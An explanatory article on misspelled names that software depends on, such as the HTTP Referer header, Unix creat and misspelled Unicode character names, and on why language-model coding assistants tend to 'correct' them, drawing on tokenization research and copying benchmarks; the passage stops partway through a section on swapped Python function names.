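# Misspelled names that software depends on, and how coding assistants wrongly correct them

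## How a misspelled name becomes one that software depends on

A frozen misspelling is a nonstandard spelling that other software, stored data or a published standard depends on, so changing it in one place breaks something. The best-known example is `Referer`, a misspelling of "referrer", which is the name of the line in a web request that gives the address of the page the reader came from. Another is `creat`, the Unix operating system's call for creating a file. A typo is an unintended spelling that nothing else depends on, so anyone can correct it without breaking anything.

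Frozen misspellings have existed for decades. They matter again because programmers now leave much of their writing and editing to coding assistants built on language models, and an assistant can use the dictionary spelling where the software requires the frozen one. This error is called a false correction, and why it does harm depends on how a program uses the name.

### Who looks a name up

Many of the names in source code are identifiers, which are names of variables, functions or classes that a compiler or interpreter looks up. A compiler translates source code before the program runs, and an interpreter executes it directly. Neither checks whether identifiers are correctly spelled English words. When a programmer declares a variable `adress` and uses `adress` ten lines later, the compiler connects the two places because the characters match. `address` or even `qqq` would work equally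 well if the programmer used it in both places.

A string key is a name held as text, which the program matches while it runs. Field names in JSON (a common text format for exchanging data) are string keys, and so are web header names, database columns and settings. These two Python functions share one:

```python
def pack(order):
    return {"recieved": order.date}

def show(message):
    return message["recieved"]
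```

Here `pack`, `show`, `order` and `message` are identifiers, and `"recieved"` is a string key. `pack` stores a date under that key and `show` reads it back, so the code works despite the misspelling. If somebody corrects the spelling only in `show`, it will look up a key that doesn't exist. If somebody corrects both functions, the code works again, provided nothing else uses the old key. But suppose that `pack` runs on a shop's server and `show` runs on customers' phones, and that separate teams maintain them on separate release schedules. Phones with last year's version will still look up `"recieved"` even after the server team corrects `pack`.

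A boundary is the point where a name leaves the code that somebody is editing and goes over a network, into storage or into another package. An interface contract is what two separately changeable pieces of software must agree on to work together, including the exact spelling of names.

| Who matches the letters | Example | What has to change together |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler, inside one program | a local variable `adress` | every use in that program |
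| The same program at run time | a key that one function writes and its neighbour reads | every use in that program, with no compiler to check |
| Another program | a JSON field in a service's reply, or a function in a published library | every program that reads the field or calls the function |
| A program reading stored data | a database column, a key in a saved settings file | the code and all the data already saved |
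| Any program that follows a standard | the header `Referer` | the standard and all its implementations |

Whether a name is an identifier or a string key is only a rough guide to whether it is safe to change. A library function's name is an identifier, for example, but changing it can break any code that calls the function.

### Referer

Browsers use the HTTP protocol to request pages from web servers. Its first version had no headers; a request consisted of the word GET and a path. The blog post *Why "Referer"?* (2019) finds the Referer header, already missing its fourth "r", in a 1992 definition of HTTP. The header recorded which page a visitor came from, so that a server could list the pages that linked to it and someone could trace and fix bad links.

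It is uncertain who dropped the letter. Phillip Hallam-Baker, who worked at the physics laboratory CERN, suggested the field to Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, but has given conflicting accounts of the spelling. Hallam-Baker (1995) recalled sending Berners-Lee a note with the suggestion. He did not think he had named the field, and considered the spelling "down to Tim". Sixteen months later, Hallam-Baker (1996) told the same mailing list that he had picked the spelling himself, in a parody of postmodern theory that also commends `Referer` for being a byte shorter. In a message from September 2000, which the post *Why "Referer"?* quotes, he again spoke of "my choice of spelling" and said he was trying to get the Oxford English Dictionary to adopt it. According to the post, Wikipedia went with the later version. The post prefers the 1995 account because it is closest to the events.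 That seems right, since the 1996 claim is entirely a joke, but the 1995 account doesn't settle the matter either, because Hallam-Baker was recalling events from three years earlier.

The 1995 message was part of a short exchange on the mailing list of the group standardising HTTP. On the evening of 9 March, Franks (1995), a mathematician at Northwestern University, asked whether anyone else had noticed that the header was "spelled wrong". Hedlund (1995) wondered 24 minutes later whether the spelling was correct in Britain, which it isn't. Fielding (1995), who went on to edit the HTTP standard, replied that the spelling checker `spell` recognised neither form and that they should blame France. Hallam-Baker's message followed the next day. None of the four proposed changing anything.

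In principle, there was still time to correct the spelling. RFC 1945, which defined HTTP/1.0, came out only in May 1996, more than a year after the exchange, as the blog post *The spelling error made 200 billion times a day* points out. (Internet specifications are published in a series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs.) But browsers and servers already used the header. *Why "Referer"?* supposes that HTTP was by then so widely used that nobody wanted a large coordinated effort to fix a minor misspelling. Nobody in the 1995 messages gives that reason, so this is a reconstruction.

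The complaints resumed in July 1996, when Aronesty (1996) told the same mailing list that Netscape's browser sent "Referer" and the web's common code library produced "Referer", but NASA and Netscape's own JavaScript documentation used "referrer". Jernigan (1996) answered, "It's in the spec so forget about changing it," and added that nothing required anyone to use that spelling outside the headers. Masinter (1996) replied with an excerpt from the draft of HTTP/1.1, which by then read `Referer[sic]`.

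That wording went into RFC 2068 in January 1997. *14.37 Referer* (Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia) reproduces the section, which explains that the address is that of the "referrer", "although the header field is misspelled". RFC 2616 repeated the sentence in 1999. *RFC Errata* (Roche, 2010) gives the full text of a reader's proposed correction to that sentence, which changed a point about redirects but kept both the misspelling and the "[sic]". The current standard, RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), still defines `Referer` and notes that the name is a misspelling.

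Later web features mostly use the standard spelling, as Jernigan advised. JavaScript code in a page reads the same address from `document.referrer`. In 2007 the group drafting HTML argued over how to spell a link attribute that would stop browsers from sending the header. Some participants wanted `noreferer`, for consistency with HTTP, and one asked whether the specification could accept both spellings. Adler (2007), in *several messages about a way to disable referer headers for links*, wrote that Apple's Safari team had always treated the misspelling as part of HTTP and kept it out of other contexts. HTML now uses `noreferrer`. The newer `Referrer-Policy` header, which lets a site control how much of the address browsers send, also has the double "r".

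So a web developer needs both spellings, sometimes in the same file, and using one in place of the other is an error. A rule such as "always keep the old spelling" would therefore fail, and so would always using the dictionary spelling.

### creat

A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Unix call `creat` makes a new file, or empties an existing one, and opens it for writing. An early description survives in a draft manual by Dennis Ritchie, one of the two main creators of Unix. Doug McIlroy, a colleague of Ritchie's at Bell Labs, found the draft in 2015 among another colleague's papers. He dates it to about mid-1971 in a note that the Unix Heritage Society (TUHS) preserves with the scan.

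Whoever shortened `create` to `creat` knew how to spell the word, because the draft of *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* uses both spellings, as Neukirchen (2015) noticed in *Scan of "Edition 0" manual*. In the body, Ritchie presents the calls in an invented higher-level notation, for the reader's convenience, and writes `create(name, mode)`. The appendix gives the calls "in their actual form", and the same operation is `sys creat`. Similarly, he writes `execute` in the explanation and `sys exec` in the appendix.

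The appendix also shows that the spelling mattered only when a program was assembled. The assembler, the program that turned these instructions into machine code, replaced `creat` with a number, and the kernel received only that number. A programmer who wrote `create` would have got an error, but programs already in machine code would have kept running even if the name had changed. In *system call __NR_creat is different from __NR_open*, a comment on Linux header files, jreiser (2024) lists `creat` as call 85 on 64-bit systems but still as call 8 on 32-bit ones, the number it had in November 1971.

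Later Unix systems extended `open`, a more general call, so that it could also create files. Programmers request this with a flag, a named constant, called `O_CREAT`. Horsfall (2014), in *speaking of early C compilers*, complained that the spelling "lives on" in that name. The extension made `creat` itself superfluous, and *why wasn't creat called create* (2014) quotes a manual passage that calls the function "redundant". Systems kept `creat` for the programs that call it.

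While writing *The Unix Programming Environment*, Rob Pike and Brian Kernighan asked Ken Thompson, who wrote the first Unix, what he would do differently if he designed the system again. Pike (2020), in *pronouncing \*nix formulas*, gives the reply as "I'd spell creat with an 'e'", and a few days later Pike pointed a doubter to the bottom of page 204 of the book. This famous comment circulates in many versions, some of which credit Ritchie.

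The remark expresses regret but gives no reason for the spelling. The person who asked *why wasn't creat called create* wanted that reason and got only the joke. Two explanations circulate, and one is more trustworthy than the other.

McIlroy, who was there, told the USENIX magazine *;login:* (2016) that typing long names is slow and that he knew of "no other reason for short names". In the same answer, he called `creat` a "quirky contraction". He was talking about Unix names in general and didn't explain why anyone thought one letter worth saving. His explanation fits the draft manual, where 20 of the 21 calls in Ritchie's appendix have five letters or fewer.

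The other explanation is technical, and the evidence is against it. In *Not a typewriter*, von Brand (2001) guessed that the old Unix linker, which joins separately compiled pieces of a program, guaranteed only six characters in a name, and that the C compiler used one of them for a leading underscore. That would leave room for `_creat` but not `_create`. But in the discussion *early cc variable and function names*, Unix veterans recalled that early compilers kept seven characters besides the underscore, enough for `_create`. Milo (2014) gave the same figure in reply to a test on the fifth edition of Unix, in which the functions `test1234` and `test1235` collided as `_test123`. The order of events is also wrong, because Ritchie's draft already has `creat`, and the languages it lists for the system include an assembler and B, the predecessor of C, but not C. A strict five-letter limit would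 also have ruled out `unlink`, which has six letters, like "create". It is the only call in Ritchie's appendix with more than five letters, and it also appears in still older code for the PDP-7 computer that he posted in *dsw*.

The likeliest story is therefore a habit of clipping names, with nobody on record about this one.

### Why the spelling stays

In both histories, the people best placed to correct the misspelling knew about it, had the authority to publish a different name, and left it alone. The work a correction would create for other people explains this better than laziness does. If *n* separately maintained programs use a name, and changing, testing and releasing each one takes *c* hours, a correction takes *n* × *c* hours, most of them other people's. That is trivial for one program but enormous for every browser and web server in the world, even if each takes only an afternoon.

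Correcting a name in a network protocol adds work that this multiplication leaves out. Nobody can switch all browsers and servers on the same day, so correcting `Referer` would at first have left two names in use instead of one. For years, servers would have had to accept both `Referer` and `Referrer`, until the last old browser disappeared, and nobody could know when that would be.

The benefit of correcting the name also grows with the number of users, since each new developer stumbles over it once. But each loses only minutes, and a "[sic]" in the specification saves some of that time with almost no effort. None of these sources measures the time or work involved in either choice, so the argument is based on these cases and on arithmetic.

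A case where the correction succeeded supports this. On 10 November 2009, the day Google made its programming language Go public, Thompson himself committed a change to Go's file library. The change, *spell it with an "e"* (Thompson, 2009), added one line defining `O_CREATE` as a second name for `O_CREAT`. In April 2011 the Go project (2011) wrote an automatic fixer that renamed `O_CREAT` to `O_CREATE` in users' own code. The fixer parses a file, checks that it imports the `os` package, and renames only references to that package's constant, leaving the same letters in quoted text unchanged. Go was young and had not yet promised its users a stable interface, and one tool could make the edit for anyone who ran it, so *c*, in the terms used above, had fallen close to zero.

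The old spelling still appears in the source of one of Go's tools. In July 2023, orangekame3 (2023), in *cmd/cgo*, reported a function called `creat` there as a typo, then had second thoughts and quoted Thompson's remark underneath. The function is a small helper around Go's own `os.Create`, so unlike the Unix call, it could be renamed without breaking other software.

Software engineers call the wider pattern Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour they can observe, regardless of what is documented. Wright's colleague Titus Winters named the law, and the two discuss it with Tom Manshreck in *Software Engineering at Google* (2020). It is an observation from practice. The law is hardly needed to explain why software depends on `Referer`, because the specification defines that spelling, but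 it matters for undocumented names. If a service's replies happen to contain an undocumented field called `recieved` and one customer's script reads it, correcting the spelling would break the script, and the people who run the service may not know that anyone depends on it.

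## Where to expect misspellings that must stay

Many programmers recognise `Referer” and `creat`, but other misspellings that software depends on are more obscure, and somebody who meets one while working has no particular reason to trust that it should stay. It helps to know where these misspellings turn up and why each one has to stay, because the reason determines who could change the spelling and what would break. The examples here show that each kind exists, but not how common it is.

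### Names in published standards

The Unicode standard gives every character a number, called a code point, and an official name. Character U+FE18, a bracket for vertical text, is named `PRESENTATION FORM FOR VERTICAL RIGHT WHITE LENTICULAR BRAKCET`. The last word should be "bracket", but since version 2.0 the Unicode Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard* has prohibited changing the name of any character already in the standard.

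Freytag, McGowan and Whistler (2024), who maintain a list of known errors in the names, explain why. They consider stability and uniqueness much more important than correctness, because many other technical standards use the names as identifiers. Changing a name would be almost as disruptive as changing the character's number. Programs rely on the names too. In Python, a programmer can write a character inside quoted text as `\N{...}`, with the official name between the braces.

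Their list contains several kinds of error:

| Code point | Official name | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| U+FE18 | `PRESENTATION FORM FOR VERTICAL RIGHT WHITE LENTICULAR BRAKCET` | "brakcet" for "bracket" |
| U+1D0C5 | `BYZANTINE MUSICAL SYMBOL FHTORA SKLIRON CHROMA VASIS` | "fhtora" for "fthora" |
| U+0A01 | `GURMUKHI SIGN ADAK BINDI` | one "d", although U+0A71 is `GURMUKHI ADDAK` |
| U+AA6E | `MYANMAR LETTER KHAMTI HHA` | "hha" for "lla" |
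| U+2B7A | `LEFTWARDS TRIANGLE-HEADED ARROW WITH DOUBLE HORIZONTAL STROKE` | the strokes are vertical |

An English spelling checker would catch "brakcet". It would probably flag "fhtora", but also the correct "fthora". It would miss the copying error in the arrow's name, which consists entirely of real words. In the Gurmukhi pair, the standard spells the same word with one "d" in one name and two in the other. Both names are permanent, so an editor who made them consistent would break one of them.

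Unicode has published a corrected second name for U+FE18, but the original, which misspells "bracket" as `BRAKCET`, remains valid. Any program or data file that already contains the misspelling still needs it.

### Functions that began as internal code

An ampersand in a Windows menu label marks the letter that works as a keyboard shortcut. Programmers call that letter a mnemonic. The Windows function `SHStripMneumonic` removes the ampersand, so `Str&ing` becomes `String`, and returns the shortcut letter, `i`. Microsoft acknowledges on the function's reference page that "mnemonic" is misspelled in the name.

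In *Why is the function SHStripMneumonic misspelled?* (Raymond, 2008), the Windows developer Raymond Chen explains that somebody misspelled "mnemonic" when naming a function for use inside Microsoft. The name survived because internal functions didn't get the scrutiny that public ones do. By the time anyone considered correcting it, several teams were using the function and would all have had to change their code at once. Chen puts the benefit of doing so at zero, and the correction remained a low priority. In 2001, an order came to document every function that met certain criteria. `SHStripMneumonic` was among them, and Microsoft published it with the misspelling. After that, correcting the name would have broken every outside program that used it.

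As with `Referer`, the mistake became harder to correct once outsiders relied on it, but here an insider describes both stages. Before 2001, Microsoft could have listed every team that used the function, but afterwards it could not. When readers of Chen's post suggested ways to tidy the function before its release, he replied that they had missed the point, since Microsoft had to document the function "warts and all".

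The story also suggests looking for more cases among functions that started as private helpers. Several people have usually argued over the name of a function designed for public use, but a helper's name may have had no such review, and it can still become permanent as soon as somebody publishes the function.

### Names inside saved files

CLIP is a machine-learning model that matches images with text. Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and the software to run them, has a version with a component named `pre_layrnorm`. The intended word is "layernorm", short for layer normalisation, which rescales numbers as they pass through the model.

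The misspelled component name `pre_layrnorm` appears in CLIP's weights files as well as in the source code. When the PyTorch framework saves a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, it uses the names of the model's components as string keys. A weights file for CLIP therefore contains entries whose names include `pre_layrnorm.weight` and `pre_layrnorm.bias`. If a programmer corrects the component's name to `pre_layernorm` and then loads an old file, PyTorch by default stops with an error that lists the new name as missing and the old one as unexpected.

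Other companies' software depends on the spelling too. Cerebras, which makes computer chips for machine learning, publishes a converter that translates Hugging Face's CLIP weights into Cerebras's own format. One of the converter's rules searches for the exact text `pre_layrnorm` and replaces it with `embedding_layer.post_embed_ln`. Cerebras didn't introduce the misspelling, and it looks even more like a slip in this file. Correcting it would leave the rule searching for a name that existing CLIP files don't contain.

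The name in the code can differ from the name in the file if something translates between them. Cerebras and Hugging Face use unrelated names for the component, and the converter maps one to the other. But editing source code doesn't change existing files. In *Update LayerNorm tensor names to weight and bias (from gamma and beta)*, gabrielmbmb proposed renaming some entries in another published model to match the rest, and had to submit a new version of the weights file to do it. Even if the model's owners accepted such a proposal, copies already downloaded would keep the old names.

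### Spellings that only look wrong

The official Unicode name of the Greek letter λ is `GREEK SMALL LETTER LAMDA`, with no "b". Unlike `BRAKCET`, this spelling is not a mistake. Freytag and colleagues trace it to ISO 10646, the international standard that shares its characters with Unicode, and add that neither "lamda" nor "lambda" is more correct.

Python's keyword for creating a small unnamed function is `lambda`, so a Python programmer who works with Greek text may need both `lambda` and `LAMDA` in the same file. The list that Freytag and colleagues compiled in 2024 also records a corrected second name for `BRAKCET`, which was a mistake, but none for `LAMDA`, which was not. A program that supports these second names will therefore accept the dictionary spelling of "bracket" but reject the dictionary spelling of "lambda".

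Regional spellings cause the same trouble with more ordinary words. American English usually has "canceled" and British English "cancelled". Suppose that a payment service marks an abandoned order with the status `canceled`, and a British shop's program tests for it:

```python
if payment["status"] == "canceled":
    release_stock(payment)
```

If someone changes the word to `cancelled` to match the rest of the shop's code, the comparison will never be true and the stock will stay reserved. Both spellings are correct, so checking a dictionary won't show which one belongs there. If the shop also uses a second payment service that sends `cancelled`, its program needs both spellings.

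Standards also have this problem. A 2005 Unicode Consortium paper on defective names notes that British and American usage differ for some characters, which causes difficulties for some users. Transliteration, which means writing words from one script in another, adds more variants. Two neighbouring Korean symbols, `CIRCLED KOREAN CHARACTER CHAMKO` and `CIRCLED KOREAN CHARACTER JUEUI`, are transliterated inconsistently because nobody reconciled the positions of North and South Korea. An editor who values consistency would want to make the pair match, but these names are also permanent.

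### Package and product names

Programmers install other people's code with a package manager, a tool that looks up a name in a public registry and downloads whatever package has that name, even if the programmer meant a different one. Some registries treat a hyphen and an underscore as the same character, but none treats a misspelled English word and its dictionary form as the same package.

If somebody "corrects" an odd package name, the best outcome is that the new name doesn't exist and the installation fails. If the name belongs to an unrelated project, the installation succeeds, and the program fails later when it calls a function that the other package doesn't have. The name may also belong to an attacker. In typosquatting, attackers register near misses of popular names and wait for people to mistype them. With an oddly spelled package, the near miss is the dictionary form, which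 looks more trustworthy than the real name. Some package managers also run code from a package while installing it, so the harm can occur before anyone uses the package. These risks follow from how registries look up names, which doesn't show how often the mistake happens.

Package names are especially easy to misjudge because so many are puns, abbreviations or ordinary words with a letter added. *grobotstxt* (2020) is a Go package that reproduces Google's C++ library `robotstxt`. The "g" looks like a typo, but removing it gives the name of Google's library and also of a Rust version, *robotstxt* (Folyd, 2020). Although all three do the same job, a Go program cannot use either of the others as a drop-in replacement. The Go package also includes a command-line tool whose name imitates the deliberately bad grammar of internet jokes. The package's list of changes spells it `icanhasrobot` in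 one sentence and `icanhasrobots` in the next. At most one of these can be the name a user has to type, and English grammar can't determine which.

### Misspellings that a program needs as data

Some programs contain misspellings so that they can recognise them in their input. Google's `robotstxt` library, for example, reads `robots.txt` files, which websites use to list the addresses that crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for search engines, should avoid. The line `Disallow: /drafts/` excludes everything under that path. People often write these files by hand and misspell `disallow`. The official grammar in *RFC 9309* allows only two rule names, `allow` and `disallow`, but Google's library also accepts some misspellings.

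Google (2019) published the library after some 20 years of use, during which its developers had added code to handle the odd things that website owners write. ContentKing (2019), a website-monitoring company, read the source and found that it treats `dissalow`, `disallaw` and `diasllow` as `disallow`. Those strings must stay misspelled. If somebody corrected them, the program would repeatedly compare each line with `disallow` and no longer recognise the misspelled rules, so Google would crawl pages that their owners had tried to exclude.

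The strings have also spread to other projects. Folyd's Rust version aims to preserve all the behaviour of the original, and a comment in its source gives `disalow` as an example of a typo it accepts. *grobotstxt* has a setting called `AllowFrequentTypos`, and its developers added one more misspelling in March 2022 to match Google's version. Search Engine Journal reported in April 2026 that Gary Illyes of Google said he would probably accept more misspellings of `disallow` after an analysis turned up common ones.

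It is less certain how closely Google's live crawler follows the published code. Google describes the library as slightly modified production code, but ContentKing noticed at least one difference. The published version already ignored a rule called `Noindex`, which Google had promised to support until September 2019. Google's documentation also contradicts the code. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *List Of All The GoogleBot Robots.txt Specifications Changes*, Google tells website owners there that it doesn't support rules with simple errors or typos. Even so, the misspellings in the source code are plainly intentional.

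In a website's own `robots.txt`, by contrast, `Disalow` is a typo that the owner should correct, because a crawler that follows the official grammar will ignore the line. Once it is corrected, such crawlers will stop visiting the pages it covers. For `allow`, ContentKing found that Google's parser accepts only the exact spelling, and took this as caution, since a misread `allow` could expose pages that the owner wanted to keep out of search results. Correcting `Allaw: /drafts/public/` may therefore have the opposite effect and let Google crawl a directory it had been skipping. The owner presumably wanted this all along, but should check the change before the file goes live.

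Python's testing tools contain another deliberate list of misspellings. Programmers often test code by replacing the parts around it with mock objects, stand-ins that record how the code uses them. If `payment` is a mock, then `payment.charge.assert_called_once()` checks that the code called `charge` exactly once. But a mock creates almost any attribute that a program tries to use. Without a safeguard, `payment.charge.asert_called_once()` would create the misspelled attribute, call it and check nothing. The test would pass even if the code never charged anyone.

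Python's *unittest.mock* raises an error when a program looks up an unknown mock attribute beginning with `assert`, `assret`, `asert`, `aseert` or `assrt`. The checks for the last three date from November 2020. In *bpo-41877 Check for asert, aseert, assrt in mocks (GH-23165)*, vabr-g (2020) explains that a check of Google's code base found these misspellings in real tests, where they were causing harm.

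The change put the misspellings in both the list of forbidden prefixes and Python's own test of that list. The test looks up `asert_foo_call`, `aseert_foo_call` and `assrt_foo_call` on a mock and expects an error each time. If somebody corrected only the list, this test would fail and reveal the mistake. If they corrected both files, every line of the test would look up `assert_foo_call`. That is not a real method either, so the mock would still raise the expected error, and the test would pass even though the safeguard was gone.

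### Strings that are not words

Source code and settings files also contain secret keys, passwords and hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file to check later whether the file has changed. These strings have no correct spelling, but parts of them can look like misspelled words.

Hashes can contain apparent misspellings by chance. Programmers usually write the common SHA-256 hash as 64 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. A particular four-character sequence, such as `fcae`, which looks like a misspelling of "face", can start at 61 positions and has a 1 in 65,536 chance of appearing at each. Roughly one hash in a thousand will therefore contain it, and many other sequences also resemble words. A large project can easily store thousands of hashes, because package managers keep lists of them to verify downloads.

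Changing a single character in a file's expected hash makes the hash useless. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.clip_model* shows a typical check. The program downloads a copy of CLIP, calculates the file's SHA-256 hash and compares it with the expected one. It stops if the two differ, so "correcting" the expected hash would make it reject a good file.

In that case, the code reports that the checksum "does not not match". The second "not" in the error message is almost certainly a typo, and deleting it would not affect the comparison a few lines above.

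## Why language models tend to write the standard spelling

Copying and pasting a name preserves its spelling, but a coding assistant usually has to write the name again. Its language model predicts each part of the name from the text so far. That text contains the misspelling that the software depends on, but the standard spelling was probably far more common in the model's training data. The model's prior is how likely each spelling is based on training alone, before the current text is taken into account. The model can wrongly correct the name when this prior outweighs the current text.

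### How misspelled words split into tokens

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens: whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list. Common words usually have a token of their own. Misspellings of them rarely do, so the tokenizer has to assemble them from smaller pieces:

| Standard spelling (one token) | Misspelling | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
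| `young` | `youneg` | `you`, `neg` |
| `development` | `develoment` | `de`, `vel`, `oment` |
| `development` | `develfopment` | `dev`, `elf`, `op`, `ment` |
| `assembly` | `asssembly` | `ass`, `sembly` |

The first example comes from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), the next two from *From Tokens to Words* (2024) and the last from *LiteToken* (2026). Other tokenizers may split the same words differently.

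Some of the pieces are rare, and a model learns little about a token that seldom appears in its training data. *LiteToken* gives `sembly` as an example of a rare token that may confuse some models. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one changed character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that always use small pieces split the two spellings more consistently.

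These papers mostly concern how well models handle typos in their input. Reproducing a misspelling is a different task, but the misspelled word is split into tokens the same way. To write `asssembly`, a model has to produce one unusual token and then another, while the standard spelling takes a single common token.

### How a model chooses between the spellings

At each step the model gives every token on its list a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores: *p*(a) / *p*(b) = e^(*s*(a) − *s*(b)). The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

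Copying raises the score of tokens that appeared earlier. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, describe two ways a model could copy. It could copy by position, fetching the fifth token of the original when it needs the fifth token of the copy, or by context, looking for an earlier passage that resembles what it has just written and repeating what came next. They found signs of both in a small model they trained, and conjecture that large models also mix the two.

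For a field name, the model seems more likely to match by context. Suppose a file already contains `message["recieved"]`, and an assistant adding a function has just written `message["`. The earlier match makes `recieved` more likely, while the model's prior makes `received` more likely.

Suppose also that the tokenizer has a single token for `received` but splits `recieved` into `rec` and `ieved`. The table gives invented probabilities for the next token:

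| Where the model can see the key | `received` | `rec` | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% |
| Once, in a file it read much earlier | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Several times, just above | 4% | 95% | 1% |

The first row shows the prior alone, which is all an assistant has if it has never seen the service's actual replies. Such an assistant will almost certainly use the wrong key. In the second row, the frozen spelling is only slightly more likely than the standard one.

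Even in the third row, `rec` doesn't settle the spelling, because the same piece can begin the standard one. If the model then gives `ieved` a probability of 98% and `eived` 2%, the chance of the frozen spelling is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, and the chance of the standard one is 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 6%. If the edit uses the key in ten places and the choices are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.931¹⁰, or about 49%.

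Real choices are not independent. Once the model has written `received` in one place, it can copy that line, which makes further mistakes more likely. Software that always picks the most probable token will write `recieved` in both the second and third rows. But in the second row, a small change, such as another open file that uses `received`, could make `received` the more probable spelling.

### The Resisting Correction test

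The test closest to this problem is Resisting Correction, which uses 7,344 examples to test whether a model can repeat a sentence without improving it. It was one of eleven winning tasks, from 99 submissions, in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning tasks.

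Each prompt tells the model to repeat its input and shows a few sentences repeated exactly. It then gives a final sentence with something odd in it, such as a typo, a singular word made plural or a changed word in a famous quotation. In the published example, the final sentence has "prios" instead of "priors". The prompt ends partway through the repetition of this sentence, just before "prios", and the model passes if it gives "prios" a higher probability than "priors". Human checkers agreed with the expected answer on every example in their sample.

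Small models usually preferred the exact copy, and larger models failed more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger prior for grammatical sentences and so are less able to override it, even when instructed to.

The effect was stronger in two series of models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, that were trained further to give answers people rated highly. McKenzie and colleagues found this surprising because such training is meant to make models better at following instructions. One possible reason is that people rate well-spelled answers more highly, which would teach a model to correct spelling even when nobody asked. The contest results don't test that explanation.

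At the largest sizes, some of the models began to recover. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about twice as many parameters, or weights, as any model in the contest. On Resisting Correction, they measured these percentages of correct answers:

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
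|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| With one extra solved example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |

With PaLM, performance on six of the eleven tasks fell and then rose again as model size increased, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. Performance kept falling on four tasks and improved throughout on one. On Resisting Correction, though, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest when given only the original prompt. McKenzie and colleagues also saw signs of recovery in three other model series, but the largest model beat the smallest in only one of them, DeepMind's Chinchilla.

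The second row of the table shows that adding an example to the prompt cut the largest model's error rate from 17.3% to 1.6%. The example was another test item with its correct answer, so it showed the model an odd wording that had to be kept. In the published "prios" prompt, the sentences before the last one contain no mistakes, so copying them and correcting them would give the same result. A model could therefore interpret "repeat" as "repeat properly", and one example containing a mistake removes that ambiguity.

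Wei and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the U shape, which they call speculative. They suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, in this case producing the most likely continuation. Small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium ones do the distractor task instead of the real one, and large ones can do the real task despite the distractor. This would explain why accuracy recovers in large models, but not why the smallest PaLM model got 92.6% right, when guessing between two options would have given 50%.

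Resisting Correction supports the idea that a model's prior can override an instruction to copy. It is weak evidence of how often current assistants make false corrections, because it tests old models and compares only two possible continuations.

### How well current models copy

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce passages exactly. The passages included contract clauses, extracts from scientific articles, pieces of Python code and random strings that look like security keys. The table gives the percentage of perfect copies for three commercial models:

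| Material | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 33.3 | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| Scientific articles | 80.0 | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Code | 65.5 | 90.8 | 97.4 |
| Random strings | 81.2 | 78.4 | 99.2 |

GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite are small models from 2025, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best evidence here about more recent models. It failed on 6 of the 229 pieces of code and 2 of the 250 random strings. A copy that starts or stops in the wrong place also counts as a failure, so the low scores on contracts are poor evidence about misspelled names. The code comes from well-known projects such as FastAPI, whose names probably appear many times in a model's training data. The prior would tend to help a model copy those names, but it makes a frozen misspelling harder to copy.

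The study also examines how copying goes wrong inside a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Most tokens that the model copied correctly scored far higher than the next-best candidates. When it substituted a wrong token in the middle of a passage, the right one had typically scored only slightly lower. Such an error would look like the second row of the invented table above with the order reversed.

Familiarity doesn't explain every such mistake. In one case that Zhang and colleagues traced, the model wrote `Ipv` instead of `IPv` while copying a random string. If anything, `IPv` is the more familiar form, because it begins the names of the internet protocols IPv4 and IPv6.

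Stronger models also make copying mistakes, but on unusual material. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long strings of just two symbols and to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. In another experiment, they repeated a short block of symbols up to a length of 1,000 and changed some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the exact repetition remained. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) likewise reports failures on repetitive strings by leading models that copy random ones accurately. When Qwen3.5 was given a single character repeated 300 times, one reply was too long, another stopped early and a third was empty.

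Field names are short and rarely that repetitive, so these failures are mostly irrelevant to frozen misspellings. But Wen and colleagues' explanation, that matching by context becomes unreliable when several places look alike, could matter in ordinary code. For example, a shop might use two payment services, one that sends `canceled` and another that sends `cancelled`. Both words follow `payment["status"] ==`, so the earlier text supports both spellings, and the prior may determine which one the model writes.

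On this evidence, a recent model will usually copy a short name correctly when the name is in its context. The scores don't show how often it would copy a name correctly when that name is one letter away from a common word. Running a test like Resisting Correction on current models would come closer to measuring that.

### Swapped function names

An older experiment shows the pull of familiar names in code itself. Python lets a program give its built-in functions new names. The example below swaps `len`, which measures length, with `print`, which displays text:

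```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, the function has to call `len(print(x))` to do what its description promises. The usual `print(len(x))` is now wrong.

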